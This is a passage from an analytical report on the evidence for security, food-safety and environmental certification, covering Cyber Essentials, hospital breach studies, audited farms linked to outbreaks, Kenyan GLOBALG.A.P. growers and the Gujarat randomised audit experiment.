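Some British evidence supports the detection effect. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers a British certificate for basic security. It cites research in which 50 percent of certificate holders said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24 percent of organisations that had never held one. Attackers may prefer certified organisations, which are often larger, but uncertified ones probably also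 miss more attempts. One large charity or similar body told the evaluators that it now recorded more incidents, but fewer of them got through.

Attacks can also lead to better security, because organisations buy defences after being attacked. A survey taken a year later would show the strongest defences in the organisations with the worst history of attacks.

### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

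Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to distinguish organisations that make security part of their work from those that adopt it for show. They studied US hospitals rather than holders of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, but the situations are similar because American law requires hospitals to protect patients' data and lets them choose which technologies to use.

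The researchers assembled records on more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many security technologies each hospital used, from a list that included firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. Hospitals that used more of these technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Angst and colleagues' explanation was that some hospitals install security tools without changing how people work. No database records this, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model. The model assumes that each hospital belongs to one of two hidden groups, each with its own path of breach risk over time. It estimates both paths and the probability that a hospital belongs to each group. Risk climbed steeply in one group, which they labelled symbolic adopters. In the other, which they labelled substantive adopters, it rose from 2005 to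 2006 and then stayed roughly flat.

Angst and colleagues then compared the groups and found that symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, run for profit, religious, part of smaller hospital chains and slower to take up new technology. Other things being equal, a hospital with half as many beds had about 40 percent higher odds of being in the symbolic group. Teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters, although the researchers had predicted the reverse. The result on size is discouraging for low-capacity adopters and fits the paperwork view that weak organisations gain least.

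The data don't fully support these labels, though. Nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff worked. The model sorted them by whether their breaches increased, so the "symbolic" group was bound to have more breaches. A small, old hospital might also have more breaches because it cannot afford to replace its computers, even if its staff are sincere. The symbolic group must have been small, because by 2013 its estimated risk of a breach was 38 percentage points above the other group's, yet only about 2 percent of all hospitals reported a breach that year. The study therefore does not show how common paper compliance is.

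Even among substantive adopters, each additional security technology was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of a breach in 2005, and the gap did not close later. Angst and colleagues suspect that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers. To check whether breaches were driving the purchases, they compared one year's technology with another year's breaches, and the results barely changed. Better detection would explain the pattern at least as well as publicity. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten comes to light, and a hospital that installs intrusion detection should find more of the rest.

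The count also depends on how researchers define a victim. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in it, reasoning that most chains share a patient index. This gave 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Earlier researchers who did not count this way had found 234 in the same databases.

The study undermines the idea that acquiring more security products makes an organisation safer. It gives weaker evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches, because nobody has measured symbolic adoption independently of the breaches it is supposed to explain.

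### Five controls for small firms

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it requires every organisation to take the same five measures and does not require a risk analysis.

| Control | What the organisation has to make sure of |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Outsiders can reach only the services that need to be on the internet |
| Secure configuration | Computers and network devices run only what their job requires, with safe settings |
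| User access control | Only authorised people have accounts, and each account opens only what its owner needs |
| Malware protection | Known malicious programs and untrusted software cannot run |
| Security updates | Fixes for known flaws go in promptly, normally within 14 days |

Cyber Essentials is meant to protect organisations against common attacks that need little skill, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. At the basic level, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's equipment. Both certificates last one year. Between April 2024 and March 2025, certifiers issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates, according to the NCSC. Micro and small organisations hold more than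 two-thirds of the basic ones.

There is good evidence that the controls work when they are in place. DSIT cites two studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls dealt with 99 percent of a sample of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. The second, from 2019, found 137 flaws that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69 percent of these and partly with another 29 percent. Neither study tested whether certified firms keep the controls in place.

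For the impact evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Among certificate users, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85 percent said the scheme had improved their understanding of security risks. But confidence is a poor measure of protection, because organisations that had never been certified were confident too. Among users, 97 percent were confident that they were protected against a common attack, compared with 92 percent of the never-certified, who were more likely to say they were very confident. The evaluators did not try to compare the number of successful attacks, partly because attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them.

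The interviews are more informative because they give specific examples. About half of the 33 interviewees said the process had exposed weaknesses. A large company discovered that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their working lives, and said nobody would have been watching them otherwise. The owner of a very small firm, a mechanical engineer, had set up the security himself and thought he was doing well. He then brought in a local specialist, and together they found holes. This is the sort of learning the know-how view predicts.

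### How much selection explains

The evaluators asked users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme. The averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2. If these ratings were accurate, selection would explain almost everything and the certificate would have changed very little. DSIT suspects that users overestimate what they would have done, and the interviews support this. Ratings were highest for firewalls and malware protection, which often come with the computer, and lowest for settings, user accounts and updates, which need regular attention and are where a questionnaire is most likely to reveal a problem.

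The comparison between the two surveys can't show whether certification prevents breaches. Certifiers sent the questionnaire to their own customers, while most of the never-certified organisations answered by telephone, and only 6 percent of those called took part. The evaluators adjusted for size and region but did not match similar organisations. Selection is a little less worrying because many users did not seek certification out of a special interest in security. The most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35 percent of users, was that government contracts required it.

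Insurance claims partly avoid the detection problem, because a firm that claims has usually noticed a loss. DSIT cites an NCSC finding, from 2022 data, that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 percent fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK government put the figure at 92 percent. Neither figure appears to be adjusted for how careful the organisations were before certification.

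Selection alone could produce an 80 percent gap, but only if it were extreme. Suppose that certification changes nothing, and that careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms while careless firms make six. If every certified firm is careful and only a fifth of the others are, the certified group makes one claim per 100 firms and the other group makes five, so the certified group makes 80 percent fewer. If only 60 percent of certified firms are careful, the certified group makes three claims and the gap shrinks to 40 percent. On these invented figures, certification would have to separate careful firms from careless ones almost perfectly for selection to explain the whole gap. It is more likely that selection explains a good part of the gap and the controls explain some of the rest.

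A case from the NCSC avoids some of these problems. One of Britain's largest wealth managers asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its partnership to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80 percent. Because the whole network faced the same demand, it matters less which firms would have volunteered. Better detection should have raised the count, which makes the fall more impressive. But the NCSC mentions no comparison group, and the wealth manager may have tightened other security measures at the same time.

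### A short list or a system to design

The survey in DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent of them said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 55 percent. Some may have had good reasons, such as a certificate that covered only one department. Still, many of these organisations had gone through a much more demanding process without putting all the basic controls in place.

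This can happen because adopters of ISO/IEC 27001 have to design their own protection. Culot and colleagues found many complaints that the standard sets out what to achieve but leaves adopters to work out how, so the quality of the risk analysis depends on the expertise of the people in charge. Organisations that lack this expertise often hire consultants, but several studies warn that this can keep them from learning anything themselves. Culot and colleagues also quote a description of some implementations as "cosmetic and not substantial", though few researchers have studied how common these are.

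For the invented lender with 30 staff, Cyber Essentials reduces security to questions with clear answers, such as whether all the laptops are up to date and whether the clerk who left in June still has an account. A technician from a local computer shop can check both in an afternoon and fix any problems. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the lender would first have to work out who might want its information and choose controls to match, and it would probably copy someone else's answers.

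The managers of Cyber Essentials analyse threats on behalf of the firms that use it and review the controls every year. More than 900 assessors check the results and often give advice. A poor country might struggle to build this much quality infrastructure. It could borrow the list of controls more easily, because a firm in Nairobi runs much the same software as one in Leeds.

A fixed list like Cyber Essentials is also not meant to stop a skilled attacker targeting a particular organisation, and it does not cover what to do after a breach. The basic level can become mere paperwork because organisations answer the questions themselves. Two interviewees called it a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. Simple requirements are also not enough to bring in the smallest firms. Only 0.2 percent of British firms with fewer than ten staff have a basic certificate, compared with 31 percent of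 those with 250 or more.

The scheme seems to work as a first step. Three-quarters of users said they had gone on to do more than the five controls require, most commonly by adding ISO/IEC 27001, although some of them might have done so without the scheme. This progression resembles the tiers that the World Bank recommends.

It remains unclear whether organisations keep the controls in place after their certificates lapse. The survey included 74 organisations that had let theirs lapse, but DSIT combines their answers with those of current holders. A fair test of lasting change would be whether those 74 organisations still install updates within 14 days.

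## Whether certification makes food safer

Food contamination is easier to measure than security breaches. A laboratory can test a chicken for bacteria without relying on the processing plant's records, and American government inspectors sample both certified and uncertified plants.

Food standards have also reached many adopters with little technical capacity. An exporter may refuse to buy beans from a Kenyan family with three acres unless the family follows rules that European supermarkets wrote. Researchers have therefore been able to study both what poor farmers do under a foreign standard and whether the standard makes anyone less likely to fall ill.

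### One control point, step by step

Most food safety standards share one method, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A firm works out what could make its food dangerous, finds the steps at which it can prevent this, and watches those steps closely. Suppose a farm washes melons in a tank, dries them and puts them in cold storage. (The farm and its figures are invented.)

1. Hazard analysis. Soil on the melons can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill elderly people and that keeps growing in a refrigerator. If the farm reuses its wash water, one dirty melon can contaminate many clean ones.
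2. Critical control point. The farm chooses the wash tank, because it can stop the bacteria from spreading there and nobody will cook the melons later.
3. Critical limit. The water must always contain at least 100 parts per million of chlorine.
4. Monitoring. Every half-hour a worker dips a test strip in the water and writes down the reading.
5. Corrective action. If the reading is low, the worker stops the line and adds chlorine, and the farm holds back every melon washed since the last good reading.
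6. Verification. A supervisor checks the strips against a better instrument, and a laboratory tests swabs from the machinery for *Listeria*.
7. Records. The farm keeps the readings and notes what it did about the bad ones.

If a farm packs 200 crates an hour and a worker tests the water every half hour, a low reading puts at most 100 crates in doubt. If the worker tests only at the start and end of an eight-hour shift, a low reading at the end puts 1,600 crates in doubt, and many of them may already have been shipped. The record sheet looks the same whether the worker takes the readings or invents them all at the end of the day.

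Using the strip requires no knowledge of microbiology, so the method suits adopters with little technical capacity. But someone still has to know which hazard to look for and what limit to set.

ISO 22000 puts HACCP inside a management system with policies, responsibilities, internal audits and reviews. The Institute of Food Technologists says that FSSC 22000, a certification programme, builds on ISO 22000. Retailers and manufacturers set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in 2000 to decide which of the many competing programmes were good enough, and it recognises FSSC 22000. Lim, Zheng and Ollinger (2026) point out in *Signaling Food Safety* that GFSI's requirements include no limit on bacteria in the finished product.

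GLOBALG.A.P., which European supermarkets first developed under the name EurepGAP, sets concrete requirements for farms. *Food-safety Standards and Farmers Health* (Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel, 2009) describes the fruit and vegetable version that applied in Kenya in the mid-2000s. It had more than 250 control points, over half of them about the correct use of chemicals. Growers had to meet every "major must", which included all the points on food safety. The other points were "minor musts" or recommendations. To comply, growers generally had to switch to less harmful pesticides and build such things as pesticide stores, disposal pits, toilets and washing facilities. Small farmers could apply as a group, which inspected its own members before an outside auditor came.

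### High marks before two outbreaks

In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated food safety at a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia as "superior". The company had known when he was coming. *Salmonella* in its peanut products later made 691 people ill in the United States and Canada, and nine of them died. The recall included products from more than 350 companies.

*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) lists what went wrong with the audit. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. The company's own tests had found the bacterium as early as June 2007, but federal investigators uncovered the results only after people had fallen ill. State inspectors had also found only minor problems. Auditors working for a buyer had noticed problems that the outside auditor missed.

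The auditors of Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, noticed that a control was missing. Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the audit firm Primus Labs, gave the farm a score of 95 percent in August 2010, when the farm was putting chlorine in its wash water. The owners asked how to make the operation safer, and Bio Food Safety's president advised them to replace a cooler that reused its water. Partly on this advice, they bought and adapted second-hand potato machinery that was hard to clean.

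When another auditor from the firm came in July 2011, the farm was no longer treating the water. He recorded this, along with "major deficiencies" such as a lack of hot water for washing hands, and gave the farm 96 percent, one point more than the year before. A few weeks later, its melons caused an outbreak of *Listeria*. By January 2012, officials had counted 146 cases and 30 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the bacterium in 13 of 39 samples from the farm and named the machinery and the untreated water as probable causes.

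The farm lost no points for the missing chlorine because the FDA had only recommended it, in draft guidance. Bio Food Safety's president told a congressional committee that firms lose points for breaking regulations but not for ignoring guidance, because "guidelines are opinions". The president of Primus Labs said the company's audits check whether a client meets the industry's baseline, and that an auditor who pushed clients towards best practice would be "a rogue element".

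This defence is coherent, because the auditors applied the standard they had agreed to apply and the standard was too weak. Powell and colleagues suggest that the industry's rules for melons may have been inadequate because earlier research had concentrated on *Salmonella*. But a buyer who sees "96 percent" will probably take it as a measure of safety, and an overall percentage can hide one fatal gap among many minor passes. A rule like GLOBALG.A.P.'s major musts would avoid this if the list included the missing control.

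Powell and colleagues also criticise audits more generally. An audit covers a brief moment, often on a date the firm knows in advance. Suppliers usually pay for their own audits and may choose the cheapest, which is likely to include less time on site. Auditors cannot demand records or close a plant. Their checklists may not cover the firm's suppliers, which is how AIB came to rate a snack factory "excellent" before an outbreak in 2007.

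Certifiers reply that audits add thousands of checks at no direct cost to taxpayers, and that public inspectors can't be everywhere. Doering, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, cites an industry association whose nine members carry out more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year. With that many visits, some of the firms visited will have outbreaks even if audits do a lot of good.

Outbreaks linked to farms and plants with high audit marks show that a high mark does not guarantee safe food, but they cannot establish whether certification lowers the risk. Food Safety News' *Auditor Gave Positive Food Safety Reviews to Farms Later Linked to Outbreaks* (2014) reports that PrimusLabs gave a California lettuce farm more than 95 percent two months before an *E. coli* outbreak that made at least 33 people ill. Investigators thought the farm's lettuce was the most likely source. Such cases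 could make up most outbreaks even if plants with high marks were safer. Suppose 9,000 of a country's 10,000 food plants have high marks, and one in 1,000 of these has an outbreak each year, compared with two in 1,000 of the rest. Nine of the year's 11 outbreaks would then happen at plants with high marks, even though those plants were half as risky.

Studies that compare scores with other records give mixed results. Powell and colleagues cite a review of more than 160,000 government restaurant inspections in Tennessee, in which restaurants linked to outbreaks had scored no worse than the others. *The role of third-party certification in food safety outcomes* (Wang, 2021) compared the scores of American meat and poultry plants under one GFSI-recognised programme with government inspectors' findings at those plants. Its preliminary results suggest that the scores reflect how well plants follow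 safety rules.

A firm can also follow its routines and still sell dangerous food. In 2008, sliced meat from the Canadian company Maple Leaf Foods caused an outbreak of *Listeria* in which 22 people died. The plant had satisfied government inspectors, trained its staff and kept all the required records. It carried out more than 3,000 tests of its premises a year, far more than the law required. Some of these tests found the bacterium in the months before the outbreak, and staff dealt with each instance, but nobody recognised the pattern. The most likely source was meat trapped deep inside the slicing machines, which staff had cleaned according to the manufacturer's instructions. Maple Leaf passed the second test of transfer, since people carried out the routines, but failed the third.

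### What laboratories find on certified chicken

Lim and colleagues compared certified and uncertified plants using government inspectors' tests of raw poultry. They matched results from 592 American plants, collected between October 2023 and March 2024, with the public directories of three GFSI-recognised programmes. The results covered 13,837 tests for *Salmonella* and 7,519 for *Campylobacter*, another common cause of food poisoning. American law already requires every poultry plant to have a HACCP plan, so the comparison can only show what certification might add to that.

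Across all the samples, 8.4 percent tested positive for *Salmonella*. After adjustment for product type and plant size, the rate was four to six percentage points lower on certified poultry than on uncertified poultry, a large difference relative to that average. For *Campylobacter*, the two main programmes made no significant difference. FSSC 22000, the programme based on ISO 22000, seemed to do much better, but this result is very weak evidence because it comes from only 22 samples at two plants.

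The researchers had no records of when plants were certified, so they could not compare plants before and after certification, and they do not claim that certification caused the difference. Large retailers often require certification and may also set their own limits on bacteria. Walmart, for example, requires its chicken suppliers to cut *Salmonella* by 99.99 percent. A certified plant may therefore be cleaner because it has to meet a retailer's own requirements, and certification may have contributed nothing.

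The biggest differences were in smaller plants, those with fewer than 500 employees. Whole chickens from certified smaller plants were about 14 percentage points less likely to carry *Salmonella* and about 16 points less likely to carry *Campylobacter* than those from uncertified ones. For large plants, the difference in *Salmonella* was only about four points. Lim and colleagues suggest that smaller plants may benefit most from certification, as the know-how view predicts. But only about a tenth of the samples from very small plants came from certified ones, so the very small plants that get certified are unusual and may have been cleaner than the rest beforehand.

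Following the same plants over time should remove much of this selection effect. *The Impacts of Food Safety Certification on Producers' Safety Outcomes* does this using government test results and certification records, and finds only a weak link between certification and either bacterium.

Government testing is a useful comparison because inspectors measured the hazard itself. *Salmonella* rates on young chickens fell from 16.3 percent in 2005 to 3.5 percent in the year to April 2025, and according to Lim and colleagues, major reductions came before certification was widespread. In 2008, the government began to publish a rating for each plant based on its *Salmonella* tests, so buyers could see the result without relying on an auditor's opinion of the plant's procedures. *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (Ollinger and Rhodes, 2017) associates publication with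 fewer positive tests between 2006 and 2014. Retailers were also making stricter demands, so publication can't explain the whole improvement, and later research found that it did little to improve the worst plants.

### Pesticides on Kenyan vegetable farms

The most detailed evidence on low-capacity adopters comes from Asfaw and colleagues' study of 439 small farms in Kenya that grew vegetables for export. Of these, 149 had a GLOBALG.A.P. certificate or were preparing to get one as part of a group, and 290 were not involved in the scheme. Most farmers could hardly remember illnesses after spraying over the previous three years, so interviewers visited every three weeks through the 2005–06 season and recorded symptoms that began during spraying or within 24 hours, such as headaches, vomiting and skin irritation.

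| Average per household, or share of households | Adopters | Other export growers |
|---|---|---|
| Most hazardous pesticides (category I) | 13 g | 30 g |
| Category II | 64 g | 74 g |
| Category III | 105 g | 100 g |
| Least hazardous pesticides (category IV) | 156 g | 100 g |
| Mixed several pesticides together | 59% | 77% |
| Understood the pesticide label | 96% | 89% |
| Bathed after spraying | 99% | 93% |
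| Ate in the field while spraying | 12% | 2% |
| Hours spent spraying | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Cases of poisoning symptoms | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Cost of illness (Kenyan shillings) | 166 | 324 |

Adopters used less than half as much of the most dangerous pesticides as non-adopters, but they did not use less pesticide overall. Their total across the four categories was about 339 grams, compared with 304 for non-adopters. In *EU private agrifood standards in African high-value crops* (2008), Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel also found no significant difference in total pesticide use, but the two most toxic categories made up a smaller share of what adopters used. An earlier study of Kenyan bean growers found no difference in the types of pesticide either.

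Asfaw and colleagues suggest that exporters' demand for spotless vegetables kept total pesticide use from falling. Exporters who enforced the standard also gave farmers a weekly spraying programme, and sometimes sent their own technicians to help spray. So the switch to safer pesticides may have been partly the exporters' decision. The switch is good for farmers' health, but they might go back to cheaper, more toxic pesticides if the exporters left.

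Adopters reported 27 percent fewer cases of poisoning symptoms than other growers and spent about half as much on illness. After a statistical adjustment for the kinds of farmers who adopt, Asfaw and colleagues put the reduction in cases at about 70 percent. The higher figure calls for caution because the adjustment assumes that years of growing for export and years of owning a mobile phone affect illness only by making adoption more likely. Farmers who have grown export crops for longer may also have learned to spray more safely.

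The model also holds constant the pesticides a household used, its knowledge of labels and its hours of spraying. These are the main ways the standard could protect a farmer, so the 70 percent has to come from something else, such as protective clothing, or from differences between farmers that the adjustment missed. The simple 27 percent gap is easier to trust, but it also includes selection, since adopters had more schooling and better facilities. Adopters did use less category I pesticide, as a food standard would be expected to achieve, and in these data more use of highly toxic pesticides goes with more illness.

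Eating in the field while spraying was the only habit in the table on which adopters clearly did worse, and it was associated with substantially more poisoning. Few farmers did it, but a certified grower could evidently keep the right pesticide and still expose himself to it by eating while he sprayed.

The study measured farmers' symptoms, not pesticide residues on the beans, so it does not show that the vegetables were safer to eat. Using fewer toxic products should leave less residue on the food, but the study did not test whether the standard achieved its main purpose, protecting European customers.

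### Higher prices and safer practices

Farm certification has had clearer effects on prices than on health. *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) covers 43 evaluations from low- and middle-income countries that tried to control for selection, along with 136 qualitative studies. The results were also published in *World Development* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018). More than half of the studies are about Fairtrade, which is mainly concerned with fair terms of trade, so they are only partly evidence about food safety. The review gives effects as standardised percentages, which help compare effect sizes but are not literal changes in money or output.

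| Outcome | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that farmers received | +14% | 4 to 24% |
| Income from certified produce | +11% | 2 to 20% |
| Children's schooling | +7% | 0 to 12% |
| Wages of hired workers | −13% | −22 to −3% |
| Yields, total household income, wealth, illness | No clear effect | |

As with ISO 9001, a higher price does not prove that practices changed. Even if a farmer gains from the certified crop, her household may not be better off, because the crop may provide only a small part of the household's income or buyers may not take the whole harvest at the certified price.

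Only two of the evaluations measured illness. Both found slightly less of it, but neither result was statistically significant, and the reviewers rated both studies as having a high risk of bias. After decades of certification, there is still almost no rigorous evidence on whether it makes farmers healthier.

Hired workers are easy to overlook, although on larger farms they may do the spraying. The evidence that wages were lower under certification comes mostly from four studies in one research project. The other studies together show no clear difference, and there is no sign that certification raised workers' pay. According to the qualitative studies, labour rules in practice often covered only large plantations and processing plants, leaving out people who worked for small farmers.

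Any gains from certification tend to go to farmers who were already better off. Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel (2009), in *Investment in compliance with GlobalGAP standards*, found that Kenyan adopters differed from other growers in wealth, education and access to services. Complying gave them a high financial return, but they first had to be able to afford the buildings. Subervie and Vagneron (2014), in *The impact of globalgap certification on lychee farmers in Madagascar*, found that certified farmers sold more on average and got better prices, but only a small number of them really benefited. The farmers who had already dropped out of certification may well have been those who had gained least. Neither result shows how farmers handled their produce.

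Border inspections check safety independently of the farmer and the certifier. In the CEN-CENELEC interview, the World Bank's researchers report that products from low- and lower-middle-income countries are significantly more likely to be refused entry to the European Union and the United States. This shows that many exporters still fall short of foreign requirements, although a refusal can also come from faulty labels or documents, and inspectors may look harder at goods from some countries. The figures don't separate certified exporters from others, so they don't show how much certification helps. A grower without a laboratory nearby may follow the spraying programme exactly and learn only at a European port that the residue is above the limit.

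### What happens when the support ends

Around 2005, some European importers began to press Madagascar's lychee exporters for GLOBALG.A.P. certificates, and donors helped to pay for them. *Private certification in the Madagascar lychee export chain* reports that certification boomed in 2007 and then collapsed. *A drop of water in the Indian ocean?* links the fall in the number of certified farmers to the end of financial support for the exporters.

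Farmers who let their certificates lapse may still have the washing facilities and the habit of reading labels. Records, internal inspections and audits are more likely to stop, because they take time and money every year. The researchers counted certificates and measured income but did not report checking how farmers worked after giving up certification.

Oya and colleagues conclude that outside support from aid organisations, industry or local government seems to be a key condition for certification to work. The qualitative studies they reviewed show why it often falls short. Trainers used general toolkits that did not suit the farmers. Large groups had too few skilled advisers, so some members got little help. Farmers often could not afford to follow the advice without credit, which few schemes provided. The reviewers suggest that standards with fewer requirements might achieve more, which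 is also the idea behind the five controls in Cyber Essentials.

In rich countries, too, safety seems to depend on continued monitoring. Lim and colleagues cite research showing that American poultry plants adjusted their efforts according to how often government inspectors took samples. Powell and colleagues describe a trial at the meat company JBS, which installed cameras in 2010 so that outside auditors could watch workers at any time. Handling improved within days, and workers followed the rules more than 99 percent of the time, though the company did not say what happened when nobody was watching.

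The best-supported changes in practice are specific. Some Kenyan growers, mostly better-off ones supplying exporters, used less of the most toxic pesticides, though the evidence covers a single season. Some certified American poultry plants had less *Salmonella*, but the evidence covers six months and the plants may have been cleaner before certification. These findings favour the matching view over the other two because the farmers who changed had an exporter who told them what to spray and refused produce that did not comply. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because none of these farm studies assigned certification by lottery, as researchers have done with access to better markets for maize growers in Uganda.

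## Whether auditors can tell a working system from a paper one

Auditors passed both the melon farm that scored 96 percent before its outbreak and the Chinese factories that followed ISO 9001 only loosely. An auditor may pass a system that exists only on paper because she doesn't recognise it as one, or because she has a reason to keep quiet. Training and more time on site can help her recognise it, but they do little if her next contract depends on the firm she is judging.

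### Who hires the auditor, and what she has time to check

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets quotes from certification bodies, then chooses and pays one. If it finds the auditor too strict, it can switch to a competitor next time. The people who would gain most from a strict audit, such as borrowers whom a lender wrongly refuses, don't choose the auditor. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, describes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. It sets rules of conduct to address this, such as keeping the people who did the audit out of the decision on the certificate, but clients still pay their certifiers.

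Certifiers also have reasons to be strict. A certifier that passes everybody may lose its accreditation, and buyers may stop accepting its certificates. But both penalties depend on somebody finding out, and an outsider who sees only the certificate usually can't tell how strict the audit was.

Even an honest auditor tends to rely on documents, because they are quick to check. Suppose she has two days, or 16 hours, at the invented lender with 30 staff. If she spent all that time on the 38 controls in Annex A, she would have about 25 minutes for each and no time for the clauses. In 25 minutes she could read a policy but not telephone a sample of refused applicants.

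Suppose also that the lender was meant to review the model's errors every month and skipped four of the last 12 reviews. If the auditor picks three months at random and asks for the minutes, she has about a 75 percent chance of finding a gap. If the loan manager wrote the four missing sets of minutes one evening last week, her chance is close to zero. To catch this, she would need evidence that the lender can't easily rewrite, such as the vendor's log of when anyone opened the error figures, or separate conversations with two people who supposedly attended. A good auditor knows this and concentrates on a few risky points, but the lender usually knows when she is coming.

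### An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the payment arrangement matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose High Court in 1996 ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the licence for an inaccurate report.

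Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore charged less than it cost to take and analyse pollution samples, and presumably did not always take them. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

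Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the system for them.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
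4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, so they could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

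| Readings | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra readings within the limit in audits compared with backchecks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, but backchecks found that 59 percent did. For all pollutants together, the reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

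Some audit firms worked both for plants that hired and paid them and for plants that researchers had assigned to them, and they reported more honestly at the assigned plants. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the false readings came mostly from the way plants hired and paid them. Training auditors will therefore probably not be enough.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution independently measured at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with assigned auditors. For organic waste in water, at plants that discharged it without further treatment, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Only water pollution clearly fell, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings, which came from a few very dirty plants, are capped.

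The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest measures, closure warnings and disconnection of utilities, mostly for extreme violations. It ordered them in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more truthful audits might have changed nothing.

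Because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the reforms at once, they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay mattered. They measured the effects over only two years, and warn that auditors and backcheckers might learn to collude. They tentatively estimate that the reforms had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant, far below the value of the cleaner water and air.

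An auditor of an AI management system cannot take a physical sample, as a pollution auditor can from a chimney. If she is auditing a lender, she judges it partly against targets the lender wrote, so two honest auditors could disagree. Backchecks could still work for facts that leave records. For example, someone else could recount last month's loan refusals by type of customer from the lender's raw files and compare the result with the figures the first auditor accepted.

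An investor that owns shares in many small lenders could also copy the central fund. With 40 lenders, it could collect $5,000 from each and use the $200,000 to hire the auditors itself. Rechecking eight lenders a year at $1,500 each would add $12,000, or 6 percent. The investor would also need to act when the figures are bad, as the regulator did with the worst polluters.

### Audits of suppliers' factories

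Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

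This was not an experiment, and the researchers counted only the violations that auditors reported, not those the auditors missed. Factories that pay for their own audits could also differ from the others in ways that no adjustment captures. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment. The results on training and experience suggest that skill matters too, at least where auditors have to notice blocked exits and falsified timesheets rather than read an instrument.

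Corruption makes it harder to know what a certificate is worth. Montiel, Husted and Christmann (2012) found that ISO 14001 certification in Mexico was more common where environmental regulation was corrupt, but less common where corruption was general. Where officials sell environmental permits, a firm may want a private certificate because nobody trusts the permits. If people suspect everyone of taking bribes, they will suspect the private auditor too, and the certificate is hardly worth buying. The study concerns firms' demand for certificates, so it is not evidence on whether auditors in corrupt places were less honest.

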